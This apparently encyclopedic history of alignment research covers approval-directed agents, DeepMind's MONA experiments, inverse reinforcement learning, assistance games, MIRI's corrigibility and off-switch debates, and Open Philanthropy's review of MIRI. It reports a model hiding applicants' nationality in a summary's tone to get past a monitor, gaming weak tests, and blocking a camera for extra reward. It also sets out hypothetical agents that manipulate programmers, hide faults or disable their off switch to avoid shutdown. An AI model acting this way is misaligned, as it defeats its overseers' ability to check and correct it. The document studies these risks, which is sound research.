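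Another reader worried about Arthur's freedom to accept a new overseer, because a manipulator would only have to deceive Hugh once, into handing over control. In a later discussion of AI without goals, one participant raised the similar problem that real people could be corrupted before they could defer to wiser, idealised versions of themselves, whereas an AI whose fixed goal was to follow those versions might avoid this.

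### The debate at MIRI

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, published notes on a conversation with Soares that compared goal-directed systems with "act-based" ones. An act-based system relies on short-term predictions about people, such as what a person would do next or which action they would approve of.

Taylor thought goals based on predicting people had an important advantage, because engineers can test predictions about a person against what the person does and keep the predictors that work. They have no similar way to check that they found the right concept if they instead try to locate "paperclip" inside an AI's model of the world and make it a goal. Soares agreed that goals based on predicting people would probably be best for the first powerful AI systems, but he was less pessimistic than Taylor about the alternatives, partly because people learn new concepts from very few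 examples.

Soares worried that to predict someone who is making plans, the predictor might itself have to plan well, and that its designers might not understand how it does so. In the comments, Taylor described a system that is excellent at planning but mediocre at guessing what people want. It would predict people's plans well in training, then occasionally produce a very effective plan for the wrong goal. Another participant doubted that this called for a special theory of planning, since a system can learn to predict the weather without built-in knowledge of weather. Taylor decided to divide her time between act-based systems and MIRI's more theoretical work.

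Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician working on MIRI's problems, preferred to infer a utility function from human behaviour. Kosoy argued that a plan that kills everyone is bad because of its consequences, regardless of who approved it. An AI that maximised approval would have less reason to take over the world, but might produce an extremely contagious idea, "some kind of a hyper-efficient memetic virus". Kosoy also thought it very dangerous for AI to serve people's short-term preferences, and compared this to giving an ape the controls of nuclear missiles.

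Christiano answered that people also judge plans mainly by their consequences, so their approval would take consequences into account. He doubted that there was a single utility function to infer, since a person may be more like a committee whose members want different things. He also thought that both approaches shared a problem, because knowing exactly what people want does not help if nobody can check whether an action provides it. For example, an overseer may strongly object to any output that contains a secret message, but if the AI hides the message well, the overseer cannot tell that the output deserves a low rating.

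### Control methods that scale

In 2015 Christiano proposed judging such schemes by whether they are scalable, meaning that they keep working, and preferably work better, as AI systems become more capable. *Scalable AI control* rejects methods that would need a steady supply of new insights to keep up, but would accept one that made AI systems 1% harder to deploy.

Plain reinforcement learning becomes less safe as an AI grows more capable. Suppose a user presses a button to reward an AI for planning parties. Once the AI is much better at this than the user, it will learn to produce plans that look good instead of plans that are good. If it becomes capable enough, it may deceive or threaten the user to get the button pressed. Imitation is safer but limits performance. A car that copies human drivers will wait a few hundred milliseconds before responding to brake lights, as people do, no matter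 how good its learning system becomes. Such cars would fall behind those trained to drive well by any available means.

To apply the test, Christiano assumed that reinforcement learning would remain the dominant method and that nobody would get better at designing rewards. He thought the first assumption unlikely and the second implausible. He guessed that AI control would turn out well even if nobody did special work on it. But he compared himself to an engineer working on the safety of next year's car, who learns nothing by assuming that somebody else will fix every fault. He credited MIRI with the habit of asking what would happen if a system became extremely good at optimising its objective.

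Approval-direction can pass the test only if the overseer keeps up with the agent. In another post, Christiano described a version that he said programmers could already write. The system usually carries out the action its learner chooses, but occasionally it instead sends a description of the action to a human operator, who scores it from −1 to 1 with help from other approval-directed agents. Christiano would count the approach as a success if it could do any task that other methods could automate, without costing much more or causing side effects the operator would dislike. He expected early versions to perform poorly, partly because systems cannot easily explain some of their actions, such as why a system trained to fly a drone made a particular movement.

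This version relies on training, which Christiano had been wary of in 2014. That year he considered a "black-box" search, in which developers test many possible agents by their behaviour without understanding how they work. An agent found this way might earn high ratings in every test and still pursue something else afterwards, a problem called inner misalignment. Christiano replied that goal-directed designs had the same problem, and he thought developers were unlikely to build AI through such a search.

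He later added a note saying he no longer agreed with this part of the post. He now thought that developers could probably build approval-directed agents by black-box search or by gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to improve its score. His priority had become making this work or finding out exactly what prevented it.

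### A test at DeepMind

Google DeepMind later tested a closely related idea on trained systems. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measured objective in a way its designers did not intend. They focused on hacks that take several steps, such as interfering with a camera now to collect undeserved rewards later. They cite Christiano's 2014 proposal as having a similar aim.

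Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose, in situation s, the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + the expected total of later rewards

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the second term:

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

A(s, a) is the overseer's estimate of how useful action a, taken in state s, will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to work. A hack that succeeds three steps later adds nothing to the agent's present score unless the overseer gives credit for setting it up. The overseer must not base the estimate on what happens afterwards, since a successful hack would then earn approval.

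In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model, first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. An evaluator rewarded tests for being correct but did not check whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass, for example by giving every test the same correct answer. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better programs, although both models received the same feedback on each step. Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

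The second experiment resembles Christiano's example of secret messages. The model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the summary. In the artificial data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, but whether their income exceeded their expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

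With ordinary training, the model scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, while almost never setting off the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It wrote a favourable account of a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, but described the same figures with concern for an otherwise identical English teacher. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA was unaffected and scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

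The monitor seems to have mattered little. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the ordinarily trained model still hid it in the tone. They think it did so because it was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training can produce hidden messages than that monitoring causes them.

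The third environment was a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The task was supposed to end after one box, but an agent that blocked the camera could push in both and earn the reward twice. An agent that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera, and a MONA agent did not. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task. Even with very inaccurate estimates, they could find a planning distance that was long enough to complete the task but too short for the hack.

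Hacking returned when approval depended on results. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers rated each summary by giving it to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and checking whether the copy decided correctly. The model again learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, this time to the copy.

These experiments support the central claim that removing later rewards removes the incentive for hacks that depend on them. They provide less evidence about whether people could give useful approval during long, complicated work. The two language-model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers had designed all three tasks to make hacking possible.

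MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. An agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action, as Christiano's critics had feared. And a model that has acquired a goal of its own might carry out a multi-step hack even though training never rewarded it.

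The loss of capability follows from the design. In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move looked like a blunder to top players, who only later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated the move badly, so a MONA agent would have struggled to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA could still exceed human performance, but expect it to earn less reward than ordinary training almost by definition. In 2025 they advised developers to improve their monitoring first, and to keep MONA for future systems whose plans people could no longer evaluate.

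## Inferring goals from behaviour, and the off-switch dispute

Kosoy's alternative to approval was to infer people's goals from their behaviour. Machine learning researchers had studied this since the late 1990s as inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward function that best explains observed behaviour. In the 2010s Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley developed this into a theory of machines that defer to people, but researchers at MIRI doubted that the deference would last.

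### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Russell published three methods for the inverse problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed the observed behaviour was the best possible, and still found that a large set of reward functions would fit it. One of these gives zero reward for everything. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, this makes every way of behaving equally good, including the observed one. Ng and Russell chose among the candidates with a rule of thumb, preferring reward functions under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by a wide margin.

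Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which choices are best. Further observation can remove some of the rest. A commuter who always takes the coast road may like the view or want the fastest route, and seeing whether they still take it when a month of roadworks slows traffic there would probably show which.

People also make mistakes, so later methods used a model called "noisy rationality", in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. In the simplest version, a person choosing between two options whose values differ by 1 picks the better one about 73% of the time. The model can account for occasional mistakes but not for habitual ones. Suppose saving money is worth 1 more to someone than spending it, but they spend it on ten paydays in a row. The model gives this a probability of about two in a million, so a program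 using it would infer that the person prefers spending.

### Ambitious and narrow value learning

In his 2015 Arbital note *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano pointed out that researchers meant two different things by an AI that learns what its user wants. He described them as the ends of a spectrum. A narrow value learner learns the user's immediate aims, such as making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. An ambitious one learns what the user wants in the very long run. If humanity disappeared tomorrow, such an AI could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted.

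Christiano thought safety researchers were mostly thinking of the ambitious version, while practical engineers were mostly thinking of the narrow one. The ambitious version requires answers to questions that people are unsure about or answer inconsistently, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's. *What is narrow value learning?*, from a later series on the Alignment Forum, adds that people do not yet have standards for judging some new situations.

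An obvious objection to narrow value learning is that a clever machine could make far better long-term plans than its user, and people will eventually want such plans. Christiano replied that people's immediate aims include keeping control of their AI systems, gaining resources and finding out what they want. A machine could use all its ingenuity to pursue those aims and leave the larger questions to its users. It could also correct small errors in their deliberation, or help them carry out plans too complicated for them to manage alone. He admitted that the machine would still need a robust idea of "meaningful control".

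To show why the ambitious version is hard, Christiano described the "easy goal inference problem". The solver is given unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thought this problem was entirely unsolved, even for a person making simple decisions in a toy world.

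More data cannot help, because the table already contains everything the person would do. Better prediction cannot help either, because a perfect model of someone only lets a machine copy them. To do better than the person, the machine needs a way to identify which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. Existing methods treated mistakes as random noise added to sensible choices, which may be good enough for driving from one place to another, but Christiano doubted that this approach would work for designing a city or running a company. He also warned that the most principled answer to what a human brain is optimising is probably something like reproductive success, which is not the answer anyone wants.

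### Preferences and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalised this difficulty as a theorem. They described a person as a reward function together with a "planner", a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the behaviour the two produce together.

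Take someone who always orders tea and never coffee. At least three descriptions fit.

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What a helpful machine would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Indifferent: orders tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |

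Watching the person in other cafés would not reveal what they want, because the same three planners can account for any further choices. Asking them would not help either, since what people say is also behaviour, and an anti-rational person would describe their wishes wrongly. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Armstrong and Mindermann also used an earlier result about corrupted rewards, which shows that if every reward function remains possible, then whatever the machine does, its loss under at least one of them is at least half the largest loss any machine could cause.

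Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by program length, as AIXI does. Running the planner on the reward function produces the behaviour, so any program that specifies both also specifies the behaviour. A few more lines of code can turn that behaviour into any of the three descriptions in the table, so each is at most slightly longer than the shortest description that fits. Reversing both the planner and the reward function of the true description adds little more than two minus signs, so one cannot use simplicity even to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

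The true description is probably much longer, because it has to record every bias in detail. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description would need the size of the effect for each product. The claim that the true description is much longer is a conjecture. The proofs also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since somebody could design one in which the true description is a single character.

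People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and that designers would have to build some of these into the machine. They called such assumptions normative and compared the problem to Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". The theorem does little to undermine practical methods, which all make normative assumptions already, but it shows that observing more behaviour will never reveal whether those assumptions were right.

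It is also unclear how much people agree about how to interpret behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. The order of questions also affects the values people report. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues went further. They argued that preferences are a poor stand-in for values, partly because people cannot always rank their options, and that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role.

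### Assistance games

Russell's group changed the problem by making the person a participant. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from two faults in the plan of having a robot watch people and adopt their reward function. A robot that observes its owner in the morning should learn to fetch the owner coffee, but under this plan it would want coffee for itself. The plan also assumes that the owner makes coffee efficiently and ignores the robot, when a good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where to find the spare coffee.

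They proposed a game with two players, a human and a robot. A parameter θ describes what the human wants. The human learns θ at the start, while the robot knows only how likely each value is. At each step both players see the state of the world, and each chooses an action. Both then receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here, s is the state, a_H is the human's action and a_R is the robot's. The robot always tries to maximise this shared reward, so learning changes only its beliefs about θ, as with Bostrom's sealed envelope. Researchers now usually call the model an assistance game.

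Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used an example about office supplies to show why the human should teach. The human first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, and the robot infers that the human wants staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. When both play optimally, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

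In a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions, robots learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones. Programs generated the demonstrations, so the experiment did not test how real people teach.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that expert demonstrations can leave an observer uncertain about what a person wants, even when the person acts perfectly. Suppose there is one mug and one glass, and a guest is equally likely to want the mug in particular or any drinking vessel. A guest who wants the mug always takes it, while a guest who wants any vessel takes it half the time. After seeing the guest take the mug, the robot can be only two-thirds sure that they wanted it in particular. The paper also looks for conditions under which a single step of teaching and interpretation leads to the best solution of the whole game.

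The games are hard to solve because each player's best action depends on how the other will interpret it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the problem to one for a single decision-maker with incomplete information. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed and removed the requirement that the human be rational. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley tackled a much larger problem in the building game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. Their method, AssistanceZero, predicts the person's actions and rewards and uses the predictions to plan. It beat imitation learning and standard reinforcement learning, and people needed fewer actions to finish their buildings with its help.

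### MIRI's shutdown button

Assistance games seemed to offer an answer to a problem that MIRI had already described. In October 2014, MIRI announced a report on corrigibility, which it called a new problem area (*New paper*, 2014). In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) wrote that a corrigible system must let its programmers switch it off and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should also repair a broken safety measure, or at least report it, and any new systems it builds must be corrigible too.

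They studied the simplest case, a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, but should have no reason to prevent or cause the press. Any successors it builds should also obey the button, and it should otherwise do its ordinary work. A designer might simply score the agent on its work if nobody presses the button and on shutting down if somebody does.

Suppose the work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance of a press. The agent can influence the programmers, but the effort reduces the value of its work to 9. It can lower the chance of a press to 10%, for example by hiding a fault, or raise it to 90% by behaving alarmingly.

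| Score for shutting down | Does not interfere | Makes a press less likely | Makes a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

If the agent scores 0 for being shut down, it hides the fault, and if it scores 20, it frightens the programmers into pressing the button. It avoids manipulating them only when the scores for shutting down and for continuing to run are equal, which Armstrong's indifference method aims to achieve. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements.

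They also rejected penalties for deception, because the agent would look for ways to mislead people that the penalty did not cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Uncertainty about the utility function did not satisfy them either. For example, an agent that must maximise people's inner satisfaction but does not know what produces it would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anybody who tried to stop it from drugging people.

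*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists uncertainty, indifference and ignorance as ways to counter a machine's incentive to preserve itself. An ignorant agent plans as if nobody will ever switch it off or change its software, as some common learning algorithms already do.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues argued that the right kind of uncertainty gives a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. It can disable the switch and act at once, which produces U; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

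A rational human who knows U lets the robot proceed when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore produces whichever of U and 0 is larger. The robot doesn't know U, so it compares averages over everything it considers possible:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the robot's two other options. The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, so its average cannot be smaller than the average of either. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

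Suppose a robot plans to clear out its owner's garage. It estimates a 60% chance that the owner will be pleased, which is worth 10, and a 40% chance that it will throw away treasured possessions, which is worth −10. Clearing the garage at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If the robot waits, the owner will stop it in the bad cases, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. A robot that is 99% sure the owner will be pleased gains much less from waiting, since acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9.

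The human's choice has to depend on U, because if people pressed the switch at random, waiting would never be better than the best of the other two options. Human error, such as an owner making the wrong decision with some fixed probability, brings the choice closer to random.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Acts at once | Waits, owner never errs | Waits, owner errs 5% of the time | Error rate above which it stops waiting |
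|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1% |

A confident robot therefore disables its switch even if its owner is right 95% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this was sometimes correct. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

Their own model of error makes mistakes rarer when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

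σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the robot proceed, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises as the plan gets better. P(correction) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is more uncertain and the human has better judgment. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the overruling were unrelated to U.

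Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible about what the human wants, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose. In simulations, the loss grew with the number of actions the robot had to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a workshop in MIRI's MIRIx programme, solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let a human with limited rationality send messages about their preferences, and again found that the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences. They also considered people who cannot compare some of their options, and whose preferences therefore can't be represented by a single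 utility number.

The original result depends on the human knowing U. Suppose a household robot smells gas and goes to break a window. Its owner, watching through a camera, sees only that it is about to smash the window and reasonably switches it off. A robot that foresees this will break the window before the owner can switch it off. In 2024 Andrew Garber and colleagues, including Russell, studied off-switch games in which each side sees only part of the situation. They proved that even when the human is perfectly rational, the best joint strategy may have the robot avoid shutdown. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information never lowers their expected payoff, but it can make the robot defer less.

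### When the machine's model is wrong

A more basic objection is that the theorem assumes the robot has the right set of possible rewards and assigns sensible probabilities to them. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, which MIRI helped to fund, Carey (2017) examined what happens if a programmer makes a mistake.

In Carey's example, a machine can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign in the reward function. If they have, the machine calculates that the risky path is worth 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky path whatever it learns about θ.

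If the human tells the faulty machine to shut down, it may infer from the instruction that θ is 1 and then calculate an expected payoff of 54 from carrying on. The disaster happens in 5% of cases and lowers the average payoff by 2.5. No human strategy can make up for that, because the best possible payoff in the other cases is 2.

Programming the machine to obey every shutdown command helps, because the human can order the safe path and then a shutdown. This yields 1 if the machine works properly and 0 if it does not, or 0.9 on average. But a machine that knows about the override may avoid any situation in which somebody can use it. Indifference did not reliably fix this, because the machine might dismantle the button for parts, like Armstrong's AI with the explosives.

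A shutdown button is meant to work when everything else has failed, so Carey thought it should depend on as little as possible, such as one small program that engineers have checked. In an assistance game, it depends on the whole reward function and all the machine's prior beliefs. Carey chose the size of the penalty and the 10% error rate for illustration, so the example does not show how common such failures would be. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left the problem of errors in the model to future work.

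### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's objection, which he called the problem of fully updated deference, applies even without an initial programming error. A machine defers because people have information about its goal that it lacks. It might achieve that goal better by getting the information than by deferring.

Suppose the machine considers three utility functions equally likely to be correct. Each has an ideal outcome worth 100, which is worth nothing under the other two. Without the machine, people would achieve 60 under the correct function. If the machine guesses which function is correct, it expects about 33, so it prefers shutting down to guessing. But it may be able to evade the shutdown, study people until it knows which function is correct, and then achieve 100. A machine that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is still uncertain.

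Designers could try to make the machine believe it has nothing more to learn from watching people. But then it would also learn nothing from seeing someone reach for the switch, and it would have no reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted a version of the problem in 2016. In their game the robot learns only from the human's decision, and they wrote that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide.

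The blogger Scott Alexander tried to explain the dispute to outsiders in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). In his story, people think they have built an AI that serves their preferences, but it wants to fill the universe with paperclips in their favourite colour. They argue that it should let them switch it off, because it doesn't know which colour that is. Since the AI is uncertain only about the colour, it asks them, they tell it, and it goes ahead.

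Defenders of the uncertainty approach argued that people would not have to manage without the AI after a shutdown, since they could repair it and start it again. Suppose people could then achieve a value of 98, while the machine could achieve 100 if unopposed but only 95 if it had to resist them. The machine should then allow the shutdown. Another reply was that a machine which has correctly learned everything about people's values has no reason to keep deferring, and that it makes no sense to demand this. A commenter quoted in *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* agreed that uncertainty matters only while there is something left to learn, but did not find the problem very compelling.

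The two sides mostly accept each other's mathematics. A machine that starts with the right set of possible human values and the right account of human error stops deferring to people only when it no longer needs to. If those starting assumptions are wrong, it can become sure of something false and treat every objection as a human mistake. Russell's side therefore needs starting assumptions that lead to the truth, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that observation alone cannot supply them. The best hope for Russell's side is probably a machine that considers a very wide range of possible values. Carey answered that reasoning about all of them would take far too much computation, and that every shortcut could introduce new errors.

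Armstrong's older worry about motivated value selection applies here too. In an assistance game, θ is fixed before play begins, so the robot cannot change it. A real machine has to estimate θ from people's behaviour, and if its rule for doing so is bad, it could gain by changing that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann suggested detecting such manipulation by checking whether the machine pushes people into situations where they act badly by their own standards, but that check again requires knowing what people want.

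In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI chooses at each of many steps whether to act or ask for oversight. The original off-switch game is the special case with one decision and a human who can only permit the action or switch the AI off. The AI's reason to ask comes from the rewards it has learned rather than from built-in uncertainty about what the human wants, so it can keep asking even after it has learned a great deal about people. Its designers still have to choose rewards that make asking worthwhile.

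## How funders and researchers judged MIRI's programme

MIRI's researchers raised many of the objections to other people's proposals, including assistance games. From 2013 to 2017, the most thorough critics of their own programme worked for or advised a single funder, Open Philanthropy. Few people knew the subject well enough to judge it, so the same people appear as researchers, reviewers and grant recipients.

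### The 2013 conversation

In October 2013 Karnofsky called a meeting with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. He brought two Stanford researchers who shared his doubts about MIRI's strategy: Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) lists the disagreements in both Steinhardt's and Yudkowsky's wording, because the two did not try to agree on a neutral version.

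In the edited transcript, which MIRI released with the list, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could give a finished AI project a set of results that would make its system safe, and thought the project would have to work with safety in mind from the start. Muehlhauser thought the easiest route to human-level AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and other narrow methods, and that a safe system would need a very different architecture.

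Amodei asked whether a Friendly AI could include a hypothetical Google vision system that was as good as the human visual cortex but used statistical methods whose inner workings nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky was "basically happy" with that, as long as the learning algorithm was well understood and the module only formed beliefs about the world. He was much more worried about opaque parts that choose actions, especially changes to the system's own code, where one error could permanently alter its purpose. So they disagreed less about opaque modules than about whole systems. Yudkowsky thought engineers might reuse pieces of an existing AI but probably could not fit a safe architecture on top of it. Steinhardt thought that the more technical safety work researchers did, the later in development they could add safety to a system. Building it in from the start would take less technical work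 but much more persuasion.

They also argued about testing. Yudkowsky accepted statistical guarantees where their conditions hold. If 1,000 independent draws from a barrel all succeed, he would trust the next to have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. (Laplace's rule of succession gives 1 in 1,002, assuming every failure rate was equally likely beforehand.) But he argued that an AI's behaviour after it becomes superintelligent is not another draw from the same barrel. He imagined an AI that makes people happy because that is its only way to make them smile. Once it can produce smiles directly, it covers the world in smiling faces, which 10,000 successful tests had not revealed it would do.

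Steinhardt and Amodei found this AI implausible, because it would need to understand people in detail to succeed in the tests, yet its goal would be absurdly crude. Yudkowsky answered, much as Bensinger had about the genie, that the AI would know the difference but its programmers would have misunderstood its goal. He also thought values were more fragile than beliefs, because an AI that believes things fall upwards soon runs into trouble and can use its sound beliefs to notice the error, whereas nothing similar would reveal that a tenth of its utility function was wrong. Steinhardt replied that the world changes all the time, so a system that could not cope with change would fail long before it became dangerous. That is a good reason to expect capable systems to be adaptable, but an adaptable system can still have the wrong goal. Yudkowsky, however, showed only that such a failure was possible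 and gave little reason to think it likely.

Amodei thought the central disagreement was about transparency. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out easier than he expected, it would be because AI systems' internal workings were easier to understand. He did not expect this, since researchers usually made a system work first and interpreted it afterwards, if at all. He had once invented an example for Bostrom in which a bank's neural network rejects applicants with black names although the bank has forbidden it to consider race. He believed something much like this had since happened.

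The last major disagreement was about who should do the work. Karnofsky thought the problem was far too hard for a small team and had to become an academic field, like string theory. He thought academics mainly lacked "cause neutrality", the willingness to choose problems by their importance. Yudkowsky thought they lacked other habits too, because people who proposed designs for Friendly AI rarely attacked their own ideas the way computer security experts do. Amodei and Karnofsky called this evidence circular, since it came from casual remarks about a subject that almost nobody studied seriously. Muehlhauser added that MIRI might not want to publish everything, because others could use the knowledge to build unsafe AI.

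Amodei thought a clear description in English would be enough to get academics started, but Yudkowsky believed MIRI had to solve between half and four fifths of a problem before anyone else would take it up. Yudkowsky's belief explains why MIRI spent so much time on what it called the Löbian obstacle. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An agent that acts only when it can prove an action safe therefore has trouble approving a successor that reasons by the same rules. Yudkowsky said the obstacle might never arise in a real AI, and that he valued it because it was precise enough for mathematicians to work on. Even after hearing him say this several times, Steinhardt had assumed that MIRI considered it a small but real obstacle. Anyone who judged MIRI by whether its published problems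 were vital to safe AI could easily make the same mistake.

Yudkowsky cited another open problem, the shutdown button, which later became the subject of MIRI's corrigibility report. Steinhardt suggested a program that regularly checks an input and halts when it reads a 1, but Yudkowsky objected that an agent with a goal would find a way round the check. Steinhardt came to see the difficulty but thought other problems had to come first.

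In a follow-up conversation that MIRI (2014) summarised, Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that cultural distance might be a bigger barrier between MIRI and other researchers than unfamiliar arguments. He said he would have started with poorly engineered software and society's growing reliance on autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had already drafted a paper along those lines, but some people were not excited by the framing.

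### Two research agendas

MIRI set out its agent foundations agenda at the end of 2014. Most of it concerned "highly reliable agent design", which meant describing good reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles, leaving efficiency for later. The agenda asked how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, which AIXI cannot do, and how it should make decisions when other agents can predict or copy it. Another topic, logical uncertainty, was how to assign probabilities to claims whose truth is already determined but would take too much computation to check, such as whether the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7. The agenda also asked how an agent could trust a successor smarter than itself. Smaller parts dealt with corrigibility and with value learning, which included Soares's paper.

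The second agenda, by Taylor and colleagues in 2016, assumed that advanced AI would resemble the machine learning of the day. Its eight topics included training a system to imitate people reliably, helping an overseer judge a system that knows more than the overseer does, limiting side effects, and "mild optimisation", which means getting a system to do a task well enough and then stop. These topics were closer to the work of other safety researchers, but MIRI had hardly begun on them when Open Philanthropy made its assessment.

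### Five results and twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy reviewed five results from 2015 and 2016, all on highly reliable agent design. One was by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, one by Kosoy, and three by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues. Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and the machine learning researcher Christopher Olah took part as technical advisers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as external reviewers.

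| Result | Subject | Reviewers | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar | Proof software that reasons about its own logic | 2 advisers, 1 external | Technically impressive |
| Kosoy (draft) | Good estimates for computations too hard to finish | 2 advisers, 2 external | Very mixed |
| Garrabrant and colleagues, *Inductive Coherence* | Probabilities for logical claims | 2 advisers, 2 external | Not an important result |
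| Garrabrant and colleagues, *Asymptotic Convergence* | Learning when feedback may arrive very late | 2 advisers, 2 external | Not an important result |
| Logical induction (unpublished) | Probabilities for logical claims | Dewey and Christiano | No external review |

Dewey, by then at Open Philanthropy, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions. They concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, comparing the reviewed work to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. More tentatively, they thought the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research. The advisers agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society profoundly.

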